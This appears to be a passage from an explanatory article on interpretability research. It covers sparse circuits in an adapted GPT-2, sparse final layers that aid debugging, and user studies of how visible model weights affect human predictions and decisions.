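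Yan and colleagues had more success by rewriting each matrix of a dense model as the product of two sparse ones. Each dimension between the two sparse matrices is a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. To find a circuit, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and froze the rest at their average values. They then froze the circuit's units instead and kept the rest, to see how much the task depended on the circuit.

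They compared their adapted GPT-2 with a sparse model trained from scratch that had the same number of nonzero weights. On two tasks, comparing numbers and choosing a gendered pronoun, the circuits needed roughly the same number of connections in both models. On two others, completing a function's documentation and choosing the right name, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model hardly hurt its performance or even improved it. Removing the circuit from the adapted model hurt performance on all four tasks.

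This shows that useful sparse circuits don't require sparse training from the start, at least when only about 68% of the weights are zero, as in this comparison. However, a model that could barely do the last two tasks would also lose little when its circuit was removed.

The readings of the adapted model are limited too. Yan and colleagues looked at six highly ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. Six is a small sample, and the units may change with the sample text, the starting values and the chosen level of sparsity. The new matrices only approximate the old ones, so a correct description of the adapted model may not be entirely true of the original. The units also haven't been tested as thoroughly as the single weights.

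### What people can do with a sparse model

Barez and colleagues propose tests in which outsiders try to predict a model's behaviour, but there seem to be no such studies of weight-sparse transformers. The closest evidence comes from networks in which only the final layer is sparse.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the earlier layers of trained networks and fitted a new final layer with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties. For ImageNet, it used 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. They then measured accuracy with only the most heavily weighted features, ten for photographs and five for film reviews, and with only the others:

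| Final layer | All features | Top features only | Other features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photographs, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The five largest weights for reviews explain nearly everything about how the sparse layer works, but almost nothing about how the dense layer works. In the dense layer, using only the five largest is little better than guessing, which is right about 50% of the time.

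They also showed people pictures of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. People were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33%. Part of the difference arises because five features are a large share of those the sparse layer uses for a class and a tiny share of those the dense layer uses. But this is also the practical advantage of sparsity, because nobody can look through 2,048 features for every class.

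The sparse layers also helped to find errors. One model for detecting abusive comments had been given extra training to stop it from treating words for religious or ethnic groups as signs of abuse. A sparse final layer let Wong and colleagues see that the model now treated these words as signs that a comment was harmless. When they added "christianity" to the end of abusive comments, the sparse version called them harmless 74% of the time. The original dense version did so 62% of the time, so it had the same fault.

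However, sparsity isn't always what people need most. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found in experiments that sparse explanations were best when people had to predict a model's output under time pressure. Without time pressure, explanations designed to be faithful worked just as well as sparse ones. Faithful explanations were also best for detecting whether a model used inputs it wasn't allowed to use, a task similar to looking for weights on irrelevant inputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes predicting a model's decisions as only a minimal requirement, because people who can do it don't necessarily make better decisions with the model's help.

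Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found such a gap in four experiments with 3,800 people. The participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in the participants' behaviour came mainly from the presentation.

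People who saw the smaller model's two weights best predicted its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its weights hidden, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. Visible weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight lowered the estimate less than people who couldn't.

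Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.
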